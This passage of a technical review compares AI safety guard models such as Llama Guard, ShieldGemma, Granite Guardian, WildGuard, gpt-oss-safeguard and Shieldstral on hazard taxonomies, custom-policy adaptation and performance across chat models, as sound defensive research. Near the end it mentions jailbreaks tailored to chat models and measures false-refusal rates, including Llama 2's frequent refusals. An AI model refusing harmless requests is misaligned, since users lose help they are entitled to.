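A test that checks only the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict would miss all of these mistakes, because the verdict is still right. The change from version 1 to version 2 was easier to notice because version 1's codes began with O rather than S. Versions 3 and 4 use the same codes, so the problem does not arise between them.

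Meta's sample code for versions 2 and 3 makes the mistake easy. The operator supplies only the conversation, and a template packaged with the model adds the category list, so installing a new model also brings in its numbering. Operators who write the list into the prompt may have more control. Inan and colleagues shuffled the category numbers during training so that the first Llama Guard would not memorise them, but Meta's model cards for later versions do not mention this step.

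### One label with two policies

Even if the software correctly reads S12 as Sexual Content, it is unclear what the guard should flag, because Meta describes the category in two ways. The model cards for Llama Guard 3 and 4 define it as responses that "contain erotica". The description that Meta's documentation gives operators to put into the prompt also covers depictions of nude adults and explicit depictions of sex acts.

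A sex-education leaflet that explains intercourse in plain detail should pass under the card's wording because it is not erotica, but an operator could reasonably expect the guard to flag it under the documentation's wording. The same is true of a picture of a nude model that a life-drawing student uploads to a service that uses Llama Guard 4.

Several other categories have the same problem:

| Code | Model card | Documentation |
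|---|---|---|
| S4 | Sexual abuse of children | Also depictions of child nudity |
| S6 | Financial, medical or legal advice; claims that dangerous activities or objects are safe | The advice only |
| S7 | Sensitive nonpublic information that could undermine someone's security | Sensitive personal information about private individuals |
| S10 | Demeaning or dehumanising people for protected characteristics | Hateful content about such people; also negative stereotypes |

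The card is sometimes stricter than the documentation. A senator's unpublished home address clearly falls under the card's definition of S7, but the documentation's definition refers to private individuals, and a senator is arguably not one. The card's wording of S6 covers a false assurance that an old electric blanket is safe to use, but the documentation's wording does not clearly cover it.

Two operators running the same version of Llama Guard can therefore both report how often it returned S12 but be counting different things. A report on a guard's performance needs to include the policy text as well as the category names.

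### What MLCommons changed in AILuminate

MLCommons released version 1.0 of its benchmark as AILuminate in December 2024. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of v0.5 had identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0.

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a list of 12 hazards in three groups:

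- **Physical:** Violent Crimes, Sex-Related Crimes, Child Sexual Exploitation, Suicide & Self-Harm, and Indiscriminate Weapons.
- **Nonphysical:** Intellectual Property, Defamation, Nonviolent Crimes, Hate, and Privacy.
- **Contextual:** Specialized Advice and Sexual Content.

Contextual hazards are harmful in some services but acceptable in others, so a tester can leave them out where they do not apply. Sexual Content, for example, may be a desired feature of an adult service but unacceptable in one for children. AILuminate's definition prohibits pornography and erotic chat but allows clinical descriptions of sex acts and encouragement of consensual ones, so the sex-education leaflet would pass.

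Elections is no longer a separate category. AILuminate treats questions about voting as requests for specialised advice, alongside medical, legal and financial questions. Such advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. An answer about voting can link to an authoritative source instead. Annotators do not check whether the advice is true.

This avoids the difficulty that made Meta leave Elections out of Llama Guard 2, since anyone can see whether an answer includes a disclaimer. But it also produces opposite verdicts from Llama Guard's policy, which prohibits only incorrect information about elections. Suppose a user asks when the polls close:

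| Chat model's answer | Llama Guard 3 and 4 policy | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct time, with no disclaimer or link | Safe | Violation |
| The wrong time, with a link to the election office | Unsafe | Acceptable |

AILuminate also has general rules for borderline cases. Widely available information is usually acceptable if the user shows no malicious intent, and characters in a story can say things that the chat model should not say itself. For example, a bank robber in a film script can urge an accomplice to go through with a heist. Llama Guard's model cards contain no such exception, so a guard that applied their wording literally might flag the scene.

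MLCommons replaced the grader as well. AILuminate combines the verdicts of several models, because a single one might favour chat models from its own developer. MLCommons considered Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as starting points, but keeps the final selection secret. Otherwise a developer could filter a chat model with the same combination of graders, and the model could earn a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The new grader makes the circularity of v0.5 less of a concern, although outsiders cannot check how much influence any one guard still has.

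### How far the guards have followed

Llama Guard 4 came out more than four months after AILuminate 1.0 but kept the older arrangement, in which Elections is a separate category. Its definition of Specialized Advice makes no exception for disclaimers. If a chat model explains how to treat a sprained ankle and recommends seeing a doctor, its answer meets AILuminate's standard but still contains medical advice under Llama Guard's definition.

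The lists also differ in smaller ways. Llama Guard and v0.5 both list prostitution among sex-related crimes, but AILuminate does not. Both versions of the MLCommons list include the nonconsensual sharing of intimate images, which Llama Guard's definition does not mention.

Some of the wording is nevertheless very similar. Both Llama Guard 2 and AILuminate describe private information as a problem if it could "undermine someone's physical, digital, or financial security". The v0.5 paper does not define Privacy, so MLCommons may have taken the phrase from Meta, or both may have used the same unpublished draft. Either way, Meta seems to have helped shape the standard as well as adopt it.

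Meta's codes are now also used to refer to the MLCommons hazards. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) built the classifiers in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* around AILuminate 1.0. They number its hazards S1 to S12 in the same order as Llama Guard 3, although MLCommons' own table has no codes. They also describe elections as an unstable thirteenth hazard outside version 1.0, but AILuminate had moved elections into Specialized Advice.

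MLCommons has considered further additions, including bias as a hazard and tests with longer conversations. Any of these could widen the gap, because a guard's training reflects the list its makers used at the time.

### The lists at Google, IBM and the Allen Institute

*ShieldGemma* defines six types of harm: Sexually Explicit Information, Hate Speech, Dangerous Content, Harassment, Violence, and Obscenity and Profanity. Google trained its text guard on all six but targeted the first four and reported results only for those. The test set had 895 examples of hate speech, 70 of violence and 40 of obscenity. Self-harm has no separate category, and instructions for suicide fall under Dangerous Content.

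For images, *ShieldGemma 2* has three policies: Sexually Explicit, Dangerous Content, and Violence & Gore. Violence became a main category, presumably because graphic injuries are a more obvious problem in pictures than in text. Users can write other policies, but Google did not fine-tune the guard for them.

IBM took the risks for Granite Guardian from its AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue of problems that AI systems can cause or suffer from. Version 3.0 has a broad criterion called "harm" and six narrower ones: social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence and jailbreaking. These overlap, so a request for help with an assault could count as violence, unethical behaviour and general harm. The operator's software specifies each criterion by name, so there are no numbered codes that could shift. The checks on retrieval and function calls have no equivalent on the MLCommons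 list, which covers harmful content rather than wrong answers in general.

The researchers behind WildGuard used 13 risk categories to generate harmful prompts for its training data. They fall into four groups:

- **Privacy:** private information about individuals, sensitive information about organisations, and copyright violations.
- **Misinformation:** false or misleading information, and misinformation that causes material harm.
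- **Harmful language:** stereotypes and discrimination, violence and physical harm, toxic language and hate speech, and sexual content.
- **Malicious uses:** cyberattacks, fraud and other illegal activities, encouragement of unethical or unsafe actions, and mental health crises and over-reliance on AI.

WildGuard and MLCommons both have 13 categories, but this is a coincidence and the lists differ. WildGuard has no separate category for medical or legal advice, for example, but covers misinformation far beyond elections. The researchers used its categories to produce varied training data, but the finished model does not report them, unlike Llama Guard.

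### One message under four policies

Suppose a user asks, "How many of my mother's sleeping pills would be too many?" The user may be caring for a forgetful mother, or may be planning to harm her or themselves. The table compares what the written policies imply about this question, and the models' actual answers may differ.

| Guard | Closest category | What the policy implies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Specialized Advice (S6); possibly Suicide & Self-Harm (S11) | Probably unsafe, because even a worried carer is asking for medical advice |
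| ShieldGemma | Dangerous Content | Safe unless the user is seeking instructions for suicide or for harming someone |
| Granite Guardian | The broad "harm" criterion | Unclear, because no narrower criterion covers medical advice or self-harm directly |
| WildGuard | Mental health crises and over-reliance | Unclear; a verdict of "harmful" would not tell the operator why |

If ShieldGemma passes a message that Llama Guard flags, both may be applying their policies correctly. But each message in a test has only one label, so a guard whose policy leads to a different label is scored as wrong.

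The lists also differ on the chat model's answer. Suppose it explains that exceeding the prescribed dose is dangerous and tells the user to call a pharmacist. AILuminate's standard would allow this because of the referral, and ShieldGemma's policy doesn't prohibit it, but it could still count as medical advice under Llama Guard's definition. An operator of a health service would probably want the user to see that answer, so the choice of list could matter more here than a few points of F1.

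### A common standard or a maker's own list

The main argument for a common standard is that it makes results comparable. Meta gave this as a reason for adopting the MLCommons list, noting that each guard tends to do best on tests that match its own policy. Meta's first guard did worse on a test that used the new categories. In 2026, Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as a baseline for their classifiers, but could not compare these directly with ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or WildGuard because the categories were too different.

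A stable list also saves work. Meta had to relabel its old conversations for version 2, but it could reuse version 3's labels in version 4 because the categories had not changed. Operators can also keep their reports and their rules for each category when they change guards.

However, a list that suits everyone will leave out hazards that matter to some providers. MLCommons describes its physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum and expects some providers to be stricter. For example, the list doesn't include profanity, which a homework service for children would want to catch. Google and IBM both have a category for it. If every guard and benchmark used the MLCommons list, a guard that ignored profanity could still get a perfect score.

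New products can also need new categories. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, puts its own list of 13 categories in the prompt for Llama Guard 3. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue for a public standard, but they changed the one they chose, AILuminate. They merged its 12 hazards into seven categories, partly because some hazards had too few public training examples, and added leaks of confidential company information.

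The case for a standard is stronger for testing than for day-to-day filtering. Buyers cannot compare guards without a shared test, but they have little reason to enforce a policy that does not suit their users. A maker could serve both purposes by keeping its own list of hazard categories and publishing a mapping to a named version of the standard, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues do.

Shared category names are not enough to make scores comparable. The guard and the test also need the same definitions and the same rules for exceptions. For example, Llama Guard and AILuminate both have a category called Specialized Advice, but they give different results for an ordinary answer such as first-aid advice followed by "see a doctor".

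## Changing the policy without releasing a new guard

An operator whose rules differ from a guard's category list may be able to edit the policy instead of switching guards. The policy is part of the guard's input on every call, so the operator can edit it in minutes without changing the model's weights. This works only if the guard bases its verdict on the new text rather than on the concept of harm it learned in training.

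### Names, descriptions and examples

Inan and colleagues describe two ways of giving Llama Guard a new policy. In zero-shot prompting, the operator puts the names of the new categories into the prompt, with or without descriptions. Few-shot prompting adds two to four examples for each category, some unsafe and some safe. The safe examples are "hard negatives", which closely resemble violations and so help the model tell the two apart.

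Suppose a user asks, "How do I distil my homemade cider into brandy?" Distilling alcohol without a licence is illegal in many countries, and the first Llama Guard's policy prohibits help with illegally producing alcohol. The guard should therefore return "unsafe" and the code for Regulated or Controlled Substances.

Now suppose a college runs a chatbot for licensed distillers. It could rewrite the category's description to cover only drugs and tobacco, and add the cider question as a safe example. Under this second policy the correct verdict is "safe", although the message and the guard have not changed.

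Simply deleting the category would be riskier, because on a literal reading the catch-all Criminal Planning category might then prohibit unlicensed distilling.

### Training a guard to use the policy in its prompt

If every training example came with the same policy, a guard could learn to ignore the policy and still get every label right. Meta therefore varied the policy during training. The table shows Meta's four methods applied to the cider question, assuming the substances category starts as number 4.

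| Change to the policy in the prompt | Correct answer | First used in |
|---|---|---|
| Remove some categories that the message does not violate | Unsafe, substances | Llama Guard 1 |
| Remove the substances category | Safe | Llama Guard 1 |
| Shuffle the numbers, so that substances becomes number 2 | Unsafe, with code O2 instead of O4 | Llama Guard 1 |
| Rewrite the policy so that it allows the message | Safe | Llama Guard 2 |

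Removing the violated category is especially useful because the correct answer becomes "safe" even though the message still looks harmful. A guard that only detects harmful-looking text will get this example wrong. However, removing and renumbering categories never introduces new definitions.

The policies that Llama 2 70B rewrote for Llama Guard 2 were meant to reverse the labels, but Meta's model card doesn't describe any check that they did, so some of the labels may be wrong.

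### How well Llama Guard adapted

Inan and colleagues tested the effect of changing the policy in Llama Guard's prompt, using OpenAI's moderation set, whose labels follow OpenAI's categories. Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with its original policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, just below the 0.856 of OpenAI's own service. Adding examples raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872.

The examples helped more than the category list did, but Llama Guard did nearly as well with the wrong policy as with the right one. This is presumably because most of the messages are safe under both policies or unsafe under both, so the test is a poor measure of how well Llama Guard handles messages on which the two policies disagree.

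Llama Guard did worse when it also had to identify the right category. OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, but Meta had trained Llama Guard to treat them as one category. Adding examples to the prompt partly fixed the problem.

The alternative is to fine-tune the guard on examples labelled under the new policy. Inan and colleagues did this with ToxicChat. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of it, so training on one policy seems to make another easier to learn.

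Meta later fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails, which labels milder content as unsafe. The table compares the fine-tuned model with MD-Judge, which was also trained on BeaverTails.

| Guard | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.736 | 0.059 |
| Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.101 |
| MD-Judge | 0.849 | 0.098 |

Fine-tuning brought Llama Guard 2 almost exactly level with MD-Judge on both measures. It also raised the false positive rate by about 70%, as might be expected when a guard learns to flag milder content. Lowering the original guard's threshold would also have raised the false positive rate, and might have produced some of the same gain in F1. Meta reports results only at a threshold of 0.5, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required new training.

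### Custom policies in ShieldGemma 2 and Granite Guardian

ShieldGemma 2's prompt contains one policy between two markers, followed by a question about whether the image violates it. The instructions forbid "any interpretation outside of the safety policy", even when an operator substitutes a policy the guard wasn't trained on. *ShieldGemma 2* recommends caching the image and the fixed part of the prompt when checking one image against several policies.

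Granite Guardian accepts a custom criterion, written by whoever deploys it, in a field called "custom_criteria". In IBM's example, the criterion is that the message contains personal information, and the user offers a social security number. The guard correctly answers "yes", even though the number has too many digits to be real. IBM warns that custom criteria require testing.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a written policy

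In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard with no built-in category list. It comes in two sizes, 20B and 120B, and handles only text. The operator supplies a policy and the content to classify, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI developed the approach for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. The company gave the model policies and content to label, and used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched those of human experts.

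The wording of the policy matters a great deal with such a model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six borderline examples. It advises against vague words such as "usually". gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best.

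The main test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right under all of them. The 120B guard scored 46.3% and the 20B guard 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the gpt-oss models they were fine-tuned from. On ToxicChat, the guards beat those models by only three or four points of F1. The guard training seems to help most when the model has to apply several policies together, although both guards still got fewer than half of those answers right.

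OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning is also slow and compute-intensive, so OpenAI's own systems use small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner checks. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches.

The advantage is that a new policy can be released on its own. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced policies for the existing guard on subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. Under the policy on dangerous activities, a teenager can ask why taking too much Benadryl for an online challenge is harmful, but the chat model must not encourage them to try it. A developer who opens a service to teenagers can add these rules without downloading another model.

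### Shieldstral: one question per call

Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, is much smaller, with 3 billion parameters. It accepts text and images and answers with a single token instead of written reasoning. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the three parts of a call: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content. An operator changes the policy by changing the question or the instruction.

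Mistral trained *Shieldstral* on about 54 million examples (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026). Most came from public datasets, but 4.4 million were contrastive examples, in which the same text has different answers depending on the question. A language model made these by rewriting harmless texts to violate one category but not a closely related one. In one example, the new text praises a plan to set a house on fire while people are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" to a question about encouraging physical violence and "no" to a question about the related category. This trains the guard on harmful text for which the correct answer is negative, as Meta did by removing violated categories.

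Mistral measured the benefit on categories it had designed separately from the training categories. With public data alone, F1 was 61.1%. Adding the contrastive examples raised it to 84.4%, as recall rose from 46% to 95% and precision fell from 91% to 76%. Mistral then averaged this model's weights with those of two others, which restored the precision and raised F1 to 88.7%.

On the final test, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which has more than six times as many parameters, scored 94.1%. Shieldstral's score is impressive for its size, but Mistral made the test with the same contrastive method as the training data, and each policy was a single short question. Real policies often have definitions and exceptions. According to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with terse ones in ROOST's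 own testing.

### Tests with unfamiliar policies

Ponak points out that a guard can do well on an ordinary safety benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the benchmark's rules, then fail when an operator's rules differ. A better test keeps the content the same and changes the policy. Researchers published several such tests in 2026.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested models on unsafe conversations after deleting only the rules that each conversation violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed for user-written policies, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model without guard training, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. With the whole policy deleted, the models called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard's verdicts therefore seem to depend more on whether there is a policy than on which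 rules it contains.

Shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%, though their order shouldn't matter either. Li and colleagues were introducing a competing guard, and they didn't run these tests on the Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or Granite Guardian families.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of those families on 265 images, each paired with an average of 7.5 policies. For example, a medical education policy might allow a nude image that a family service's policy would block. The main score, out of 100, gives credit only when a model correctly changes its verdict along with the policy.

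| Model | Accuracy | Policy-change score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 did little better than guessing and almost never adapted to policy changes. The test may be somewhat unfair to ShieldGemma 2, because each prompt combines seven policies and Google designed the guard to check one at a time. Song and colleagues' own guard did much better after training on pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. But this training only partly solves the problem, since the guard's accuracy fell from 86% on familiar kinds of policy to 70% on new ones.

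Results for gpt-oss-safeguard are better but uneven. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards allow an action only when someone has authorised it. For example, a refund might be acceptable while an employee has permission to issue it and forbidden after a manager withdraws that permission. With rules in plain language, gpt-oss-safeguard was right in all 160 cases. Three other systems, including Granite Guardian, each approved 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and rejected 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones.

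When the rules were written in formal access-control languages, gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy fell to 84.2%, mostly because it rejected permitted requests. In one case it denied someone access to an expense claim she had submitted. A general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 99.1% of the time, so the rules were clear enough to follow.

Guards have more trouble with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a guard can list every rule that a conversation violates. Policies at the first level have about 16 independent rules each. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the third expresses similar rules in invented terminology. The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right rules.

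| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule per call | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Invented terminology | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

An exact list of violated rules is a demanding standard, since a typical conversation violates about six. An operator who is only deciding whether to block a message could accept some mistakes in the list. Still, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard struggles to work out how rules affect each other. Checking one rule at a time solved most of this problem, but it required about 29 calls per conversation, and the researchers had already grouped each rule with the relevant parts of the policy.

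### Which changes a prompt can absorb

The table gives a rough guide for an operator who wants to change what a guard flags.

| Change | Is a new prompt enough? |
|---|---|
| Stop enforcing a category | Often, but some guards will keep flagging the content |
| Move the boundary within a familiar category | Probably, with a detailed description and examples from both sides |
| Add an unfamiliar category | Probably, if the guard was built for written policies |
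| Add many rules with exceptions | Only if the software splits them into separate calls |
| Flag milder content in every category | Partly; a lower threshold or fine-tuning may work better |
| Support another language, or images | No, if the guard's base model or training doesn't support it |
| Detect false claims about current events | No; the guard needs a source of facts |

The choice of guard matters most for unfamiliar categories, where Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard are the safer options. The image results give little reason to trust Llama Guard 4 or ShieldGemma 2 with a policy very different from their own. Llama Guard 4 may do better with text, which Song and colleagues did not test.

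New training doesn't fully solve the problem of current events either, because facts learned in training go out of date. For other changes, the choice between fine-tuning and prompting depends largely on how stable the policy is and how many labelled examples the operator has. A company that has enforced the same rules for years and kept its moderators' decisions could probably get better results by fine-tuning. A company facing a new kind of abuse has few examples and may revise its rules every week, so a prompt makes more sense, at least until it has enough labels to train on.

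Either way, an operator can check an edited policy much as Li and colleagues did, by taking messages that violate only the rule in question and running each one with and without that rule in the prompt. If the guard flags the messages both times, it isn't following that part of the policy, and rewording the rule may not help.

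## Whether one guard can protect many chat models

An operator can change a guard's policy without changing its weights. Changing the chat model might seem even easier, since the guard processes only the text that goes into and comes out of the chat model. A company with one chat model for customer service and another for its programmers could then use the same guard for both, and keep it when replacing either model.

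### What the makers promise

Meta ties its guards most closely to its own chat models. It recommends deploying Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1. It designed Llama Guard 4 for the Llama 4 models, such as Scout and Maverick, but also calls it compatible with Llama 3 and a "drop-in replacement" for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* describes the model used with the guard only as "a generative language model".

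Padhi and colleagues at IBM make the broadest claim, offering Granite Guardian for use "in combination with any large language model". Google recommends ShieldGemma 2 as an input filter for vision language models (chat models that accept images) or as an output filter for image generators. Google names no particular model, although it presents the guard as part of the "Gemma ecosystem". Rao and colleagues describe WildGuard as a tool for assessing conversations between users and language models in general.

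None of these statements is a test result, and "compatible" can mean two things. One is that the guard accepts a chat model's text and returns a verdict, which is almost always true. The other is that its verdicts are about as accurate as they would be with another chat model, which someone has to measure. For example, MLCommons had no trouble running the first Llama Guard on answers from 13 chat models, but the guard missed most of the unsafe answers.

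### The case for a general guard

A guard needs no access to the chat model's weights or internal calculations. It also does not need the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), because the operator's software turns the chat model's output back into ordinary text, which the guard then splits with its own tokeniser. Llama Guard 4 shares a tokeniser with Llama 4 only because it was built from that model. An operator can also use a guard with a closed model accessed over the internet.

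The argument is strongest for prompt classification. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the guard classifies the question before any chat model answers it, so the correct verdict does not depend on which model comes next. However, attackers tailor jailbreaks to the model they are attacking, so a new chat model may attract jailbreaks unlike those in the guard's training data.

Response classification is more likely to depend on the chat model. One model refuses in a single sentence, another gives a long warning and then complies, and a third agrees but gives useless instructions. A guard learns to judge responses from training examples that come from a limited set of models: Llama models for Llama Guard, three Granite and Mixtral models for the first Granite Guardian, and eight models from several developers for WildGuard.

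A general guard would also let operators combine a guard and a chat model from different makers. That would reduce the risk of shared weaknesses, provided the guard works well on the chat model's answers.

### Languages, images, tools and length

Language is the most obvious limit. IBM has trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, so "any large language model" means any model that is working in English. The mismatch affects even IBM's own models. The chat model in *granite 4.1 8b* (2026) supports twelve languages, including Arabic and Japanese, but the guard built on it supports only English, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*.

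Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages, to match Llama 3.1, and Llama Guard 4 supports the same eight. In Meta's tests on chat models' answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe answers in English but an average of 43% in the other seven languages. An operator who adds a French or Hindi service might not notice that the guard was missing more than half of the unsafe answers.

A guard can also work in languages missing from its official list, because base models can usually handle more languages than the guard's makers tested. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 9B, which officially supports only English, had an F1 of 68% on final answers in Chinese and 55% on those in English. The guard can clearly classify some Chinese text, but the Chinese and English prompts were different, so the scores don't show that it works better in Chinese.

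Checking images ties a guard more closely to a particular chat model. Meta asks operators to send images to Llama Guard 4 at the same resolution and aspect ratio they use for Llama 4. The guard cuts each image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image. If an operator pairs the guard with another company's chat model and sends that model a larger version of a photograph, the chat model might be able to read small printed instructions that are too blurred for the guard to read.

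Llama Guard 4 also does not support AI-generated images, so it is unsuitable for checking an image generator's output. ShieldGemma 2 can check these images, but it classifies each one without the surrounding conversation. A company that offers both image chat and image generation would need both guards, whichever chat model it uses.

Chat models differ in the tools they can call, and Llama Guard 3's training on tool calls covers only web searches and code. In Meta's tests, the guard wrongly flagged 17% of safe items involving searches and 13% of those involving code, compared with 4% of ordinary English answers. A chat model that can send emails or make payments raises risks that this training doesn't cover.

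Granite Guardian's check on function calls depends less on particular tools because the operator supplies a description of the available tools along with the call. Chat models write their calls in different formats, so the operator's software may have to convert them first.

Finally, a guard can process only as much text as its base model allows. The text version of ShieldGemma inherits a limit of 8,192 tokens from Gemma 2, whereas Google advertises up to 256,000 for Gemma 4. An operator who used ShieldGemma to guard Gemma 4 would have to split long conversations into pieces, and the guard could miss a harmful request spread across several pieces.

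### Llama Guard 3 in front of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 as a filter for the traffic of Llama 3 405B, the company's largest chat model at the time. Meta measured how often the system produced unsafe answers (the violation rate) and how often it refused harmless requests (the false refusal rate). The table shows how much each rate changed compared with the chat model alone.

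| Language | Violations: input filter | Violations: output filter | Violations: both | False refusals: input filter | False refusals: output filter | False refusals: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +27% | +4% | +29% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +32% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +60% | +14% | +62% |
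| Italian | −34% | −34% | −48% | +27% | +5% | +29% |
| Portuguese | −51% | −57% | −65% | +35% | +13% | +39% |
| Spanish | −41% | −50% | −60% | +26% | +10% | +27% |
| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +37% | +8% | +39% |

These are relative changes. If the chat model alone refused 3 in every 100 harmless English requests, using both filters would raise that to about 6, and using only the output filter would raise it to just under 4.

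The output filter usually worked better than the input filter. It reduced violations at least as much in six of the eight languages and caused far fewer extra refusals in all eight. But Meta later said that input filtering with Llama Guard 4 removed more violations in some internal tests, so the best arrangement may depend on the guard, the chat model or the test.

The benefit also varied by hazard. With both filters on, violations on English prompts fell by 100% for five categories, including Defamation and Elections, but by only about 60% for Privacy, Child Sexual Exploitation, and Suicide & Self-Harm. For self-harm, the input filter removed 62% of violations and the output filter 31%, while for hate the output filter removed 82% and the input filter 36%. Meta suggests that developers use such figures to decide which categories to switch on.

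These percentages may come from small counts. The three reductions for hate (36%, 82% and 91%) match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11 to the nearest percent. If the chat model produced only 11 hateful answers in the whole test, a few different verdicts would change these reductions considerably.

Llama Guard 3 cut violations by an average of 65% across all of Meta's benchmarks, but it was tested with Llama 3, which is a very favourable pairing. Meta built the guard from a Llama 3 model and trained it partly on Llama 3's answers.

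Meta also tested the guard with a second chat model. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Llama Guard 3 filtered requests for help with cyberattacks and the answers to them. It reduced violations by 50.4% for Llama 3 405B and by 53.9% for the smaller Llama 3 70B. On harmless requests that resembled such attacks, the false refusal rate was almost zero without the guard, 2% when it filtered only the answers, and 10% when it filtered both requests and answers. The two reductions are close, but both chat models come from the same family and had similar training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guard would work with another company's model.

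A guard that is equally accurate with every chat model can still be more useful for some models than for others. Suppose an input filter stops three-quarters of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests. If a chat model gives unsafe answers to 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts, the filter prevents 150 of those answers. If a more cautious model gives only 8 unsafe answers, the filter prevents 6. The filter blocks the same share of harmless requests for both models, so it may be worth using with the first but not the second.

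### Nine guards and ten chat models in 2024

In an early experiment, reported in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the same nine guards on answers from ten chat models. They took jailbreak attempts and the resulting answers from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chat models, then grouped the answers by model and dropped the models with too few.

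They measured F1 and also calibration, meaning whether a guard's confidence matches how often it is right. If a guard is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted verdicts into groups by confidence and took a weighted average of the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

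Suppose 80% of a guard's verdicts have an average confidence of 95%, but only 75% of those verdicts are correct. If its other verdicts are perfectly calibrated, the calibration error is 0.8 × 20, or 16 percentage points.

The table shows the range for four of the guards across the ten chat models.

| Guard | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) | 10.5 to 49.4 points |
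| Llama Guard 2 | 70.0% (OpenChat) | 88.9% (Qwen) | 5.8 to 39.4 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0% (Llama 2) | 91.2% (Starling) | 17.1 to 36.5 points |
| WildGuard | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 94.5% (Zephyr) | 9.2 to 37.3 points |

The differences are large, and the ones in calibration matter to any operator who uses a threshold. A guard's score of 0.9 can be quite reliable with one chat model and badly overconfident with another, so a threshold chosen for the first may be wrong for the second.

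Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is training on answers from a single source. Meta trained the Llama Guards on Llama answers, and NVIDIA trained its Aegis guards on answers from Mistral's model. One Aegis guard's scores ranged from 31% to 89%. WildGuard and two classifiers from the HarmBench project were trained on answers from a wider range of models, and their scores were steadier.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The answers came from a set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate some of their classifiers, so those classifiers had an advantage unrelated to the variety of their training data. Liu and colleagues also compared finished guards, which differ in many ways. A direct test would train the same guard twice, once on one chat model's answers and once on the same number of answers from many models.

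The results for Llama 2 also do not fit the idea that familiarity is the main factor. Eight of the nine guards, including WildGuard and the first Llama Guard, had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's answers. Familiarity should have helped the first Llama Guard, since Meta had fine-tuned it from Llama 2 and trained it on Llama answers.

A better explanation may be that Llama 2 refuses a lot. A cautious chat model gives the guard fewer unsafe answers to catch and more refusals to flag by mistake. F1 falls when fewer of the items are unsafe, even if the guard is just as good.

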